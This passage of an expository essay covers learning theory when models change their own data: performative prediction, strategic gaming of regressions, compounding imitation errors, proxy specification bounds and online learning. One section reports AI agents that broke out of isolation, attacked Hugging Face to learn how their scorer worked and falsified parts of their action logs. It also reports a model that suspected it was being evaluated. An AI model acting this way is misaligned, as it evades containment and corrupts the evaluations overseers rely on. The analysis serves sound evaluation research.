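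Sudden jumps of this kind occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at the cutoff, so a small change in the model can have a large effect on the data. When the help works, it also makes the original prediction look wrong.

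Retraining can converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss curves upward and is not too sensitive to the data, stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$ in which retraining converges to the worst model.

The coin example shows how. Let $\mu = 0$, so that the predictions create the only pattern, let $\varepsilon = 0.8$, and keep $\theta$ between −½ and ½. Retraining converges because $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/\beta = 1$. Each round shrinks $\theta$ by 20%, so the model approaches one that always predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.25. A model with $\theta = \tfrac12$ would predict heads or tails with certainty, be right 90% of the time and have a loss of 0.10.

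### When a penalty also limits manipulation

Regularization can change how much people gain from gaming a model. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a regression to honest historical data and publishes the result. (Goodhart is the economist who stated the law.) New applicants then alter their features to raise their predicted scores. If altering a feature by $a$ costs $ca^2/2$, an applicant who faces the coefficient $\beta_j$ will choose $a = \beta_j/c$. Everyone's prediction is then too high by

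$$\sum_j \beta_j\,\frac{\beta_j}{c} = \frac1c\sum_j\beta_j^2.$$

Ridge regression limits this sum of squares, so a stronger ridge penalty reduces the bias from manipulation as well as overfitting. Halving every coefficient cuts the bias by three-quarters. If manipulation takes almost no effort up to one unit and prohibitive effort beyond that, everyone alters every feature by one unit. The bias is then $\sum_j|\beta_j|$, the quantity that the lasso penalty limits.

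The type of penalty matters as well as its strength. Suppose ten features carry nearly the same information. Lasso tends to give one of them the whole coefficient, say 1, while ridge gives each about 0.1. With quadratic costs, the bias is $1/c$ under lasso but only $0.1/c$ under ridge. With the steeper costs, the bias is 1 under both penalties.

Developers usually choose the penalty's strength by how well the model predicts honest data, which ignores this bias. More data can then increase the bias. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the true squared coefficients sum to 1, and sampling noise adds another 1 to the expected sum for ordinary least squares. The best ridge penalty for honest data reduces the expected sum to about 0.5. With ten times as much data, the best penalty is weaker and the expected sum is about 0.91, so the bias from manipulation nearly doubles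 even though the estimation error falls.

A statistician who knows the cost of manipulation can correct for it directly. With the costs described so far, everyone's prediction is too high by the same amount, so lowering the intercept is enough. If costs depend on the percentage change instead, as they might for financial statements, people with larger true values exaggerate more. The bias is then less closely related to the ridge and lasso penalties, and the statistician has to reduce the slopes. For example, with an honest slope of 1, quadratic costs and $c = 2$, the corrected slope is 0.73, and applicants inflate the feature by 37%, which offsets the lower slope.

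After these corrections, applicants still spend effort on manipulation that gains them nothing. The corrections also require everyone to have the same known costs. Hennessy and Goodhart cite earlier work in which differences between people make the bias impossible to remove.

### Situations missing from the data

An agent that takes many actions changes its own data even if nobody responds to it, because each action affects the next situation. Suppose an agent learns to drive from recordings of a skilled driver and makes a mistake 1% of the time in situations like the recorded ones. A mistake puts it in a situation the driver never got into, and the agent may not have learned how to recover. The table gives the expected number of bad steps.

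| Steps | If it recovers at once | If it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Without recovery, the number of mistakes at first grows with the square of the number of steps. Held-out recordings would show a 1% error rate in every case, because the skilled driver's recordings don't include the situations that follow a mistake.

Errors also accumulate in learned simulators. Dann and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's simulated and real value. If the average error per step is fixed, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps the agent plans ahead, so planning 100 steps instead of 10 raises it about a hundredfold.

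A limit on KL divergence at each step gives less protection over long tasks, because the divergences add up. An agent that departs from the reference policy by 0.1 nats per step is 10 nats away after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000. The cap on the gain from error, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, rises from $4.5\sigma$ at 100 steps to $14\sigma$ at 1,000, where $\sigma$ is now the scale of the errors on whole trajectories.

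If the agent takes an action that the reference policy never takes, the divergence is infinite and so is the bound. A strict divergence budget would rule out that action, but it would also rule out useful new ones. A designer who wants an agent to find an unknown cure may have to allow actions that the reference policy never takes, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

### How much a designer would have to specify

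Marklund and colleagues argue that a fixed proxy would have to contain an impractical amount of information to be safe, and they give a formula for the minimum. The formula depends on how two uninformed agents perform. One acts at random, achieving little but also doing little harm. The other skilfully maximizes a meaningless reward and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants, which is much worse. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as performance below some threshold between these two levels.

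Let $v$ be this threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1, and let $u$ be the value of maximizing a meaningless reward, with an allowance for its variability. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. A safe proxy must then contain at least

$$\frac1\alpha\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

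bits of information about what the designer wants. The factor $1/\alpha$ is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough good ones for at least one to be available.

With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each human comparison provides at most one bit, so it would take billions of comparisons to supply them. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. Whether the requirement is impractical depends partly on how much information that text contains about what the designer wants.

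Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracketed expression to reach one terabyte with $v = 0.5$, $u$ would have to be about $2^{-16\ \text{trillion}}$, which means that good outcomes would be extremely rare among those a misdirected agent might produce.

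When Marklund and colleagues relax their independence assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, $\alpha$ becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be no larger than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if the outcomes in a group were possible independently of each other, each with a chance of one in a million, an agent could reach at least one outcome in a group of a million 63% of the time, and $1/\alpha$ would fall from a million to 1.6. Real outcomes probably fall between these two cases, and the size of the bound depends heavily on how strongly they are correlated.

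The assumption that the proxy never changes matters just as much. In the simplest version of the model, a designer who first learned which outcomes were possible would need to convey only the 2.3 bits in brackets, instead of 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy as the agent works. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training current systems before deploying them, and that the deployed systems don't explicitly maximize a reward. The theorem doesn't directly cover such systems, although they might behave as if they did.

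### Agents that affect or recognize the test

Updating a proxy works only if the new measurements are reliable. In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of the incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

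Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the other agents. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

This behaviour undermines several assumptions of learning theory. The theory treats a proxy error as a fixed property of a response, but an agent that tampers with the scorer changes the error. Standard error estimates treat test runs as independent, but these agents shared what they learned. The agents also looked for a way to fool the scorer on any task. A holdout of new tasks with the same scorer would not detect such a trick, because it would work there too.

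An agent can also make a test less informative by recognizing it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or acted differently because of it. But if it did behave well whenever it suspected a test, only about 40 of every 1,000 test cases could show how it behaves when it doesn't. If the model behaved well in all 1,000, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad behaviour without suspicion would be about 7%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 cases were informative. More tests of the same kind would lower this limit only slowly, and even the cases where the model suspected nothing might not resemble real use.

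The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can do these things outside a theoretical model, but not how often they do. The 1,200 agents influenced each other, so they are closer to one case than to 1,200 independent ones, and one highly persistent internal model was responsible for most of the activity. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, but nobody ran the same test with only solvable tasks to see whether that was the cause. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the very long transcripts. The 96% figure does measure how often the behaviour occurred, but only for one version of one model in one set of tests.

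### What extensions of learning theory still assume

Learning theorists can drop the assumption of a fixed data source. In *online learning*, the learner chooses a model $\theta_t$ in each round and then sees a loss that an opponent may have chosen in response. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Many algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than $T$, whatever the opponent does.

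Farina and Perdomo apply this to performative prediction. They prove that if a learner picks at random among the $T$ models such an algorithm produced, no fixed model can beat this mixture by more than $\text{Regret}_T/T$, on average, on the data those models led to. The proof compares each model's expected loss with its loss on one example drawn after people have responded to that model. These differences average to zero, which leaves only the regret, so the proof needs no assumption about how people respond. In the example where predictions alternated between 0 and 1, fitting each model to all past data instead of only the latest round makes the predictions approach ½, the best possible value.

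This guarantee compares models only on the data that the learner's own models produced, not on the data that another model would have produced. It therefore can't rule out the self-fulfilling coin's worst model, which is also stable. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst ones, and leave open when stable solutions are also optimal. The guarantee is also about average loss. Because the theorem assumes that losses are bounded, one disastrous round in 10,000 hardly affects the average, but a designer may not get another round after an irreversible disaster.

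A more cautious approach is distributional robustness, in which the designer chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions around a reference. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes retraining methods that do this. The guarantee holds only if the set includes the distribution that using the model will produce. A set defined by a limit on KL divergence excludes any distribution with situations that never occur under the reference. A limit on how far probability has to move from the reference allows new situations, but then the designer has to know that the loss can't change much between similar situations. A set wide enough to include every possible response by the agents may leave no model with an acceptable worst case.

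Retraining on new data can reduce compounding errors. If the driving agent gets correct labels for the situations its mistakes lead to, and learns to recover half the time at each step, the expected number of bad steps in 100 falls from 37 to about 2. To collect those labels, someone has to let the agent make mistakes, survive them, and know what it should have done. If other people are responding to the agent, their responses also have to be weak enough for retraining to converge.

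All three approaches also need measurements that the agent can't corrupt. An online learner has to see its real losses, a robust method needs a loss that records real harm, and retraining needs labels that describe what happened. If an agent has learned to falsify its scores, retraining on those scores will reward the falsification.
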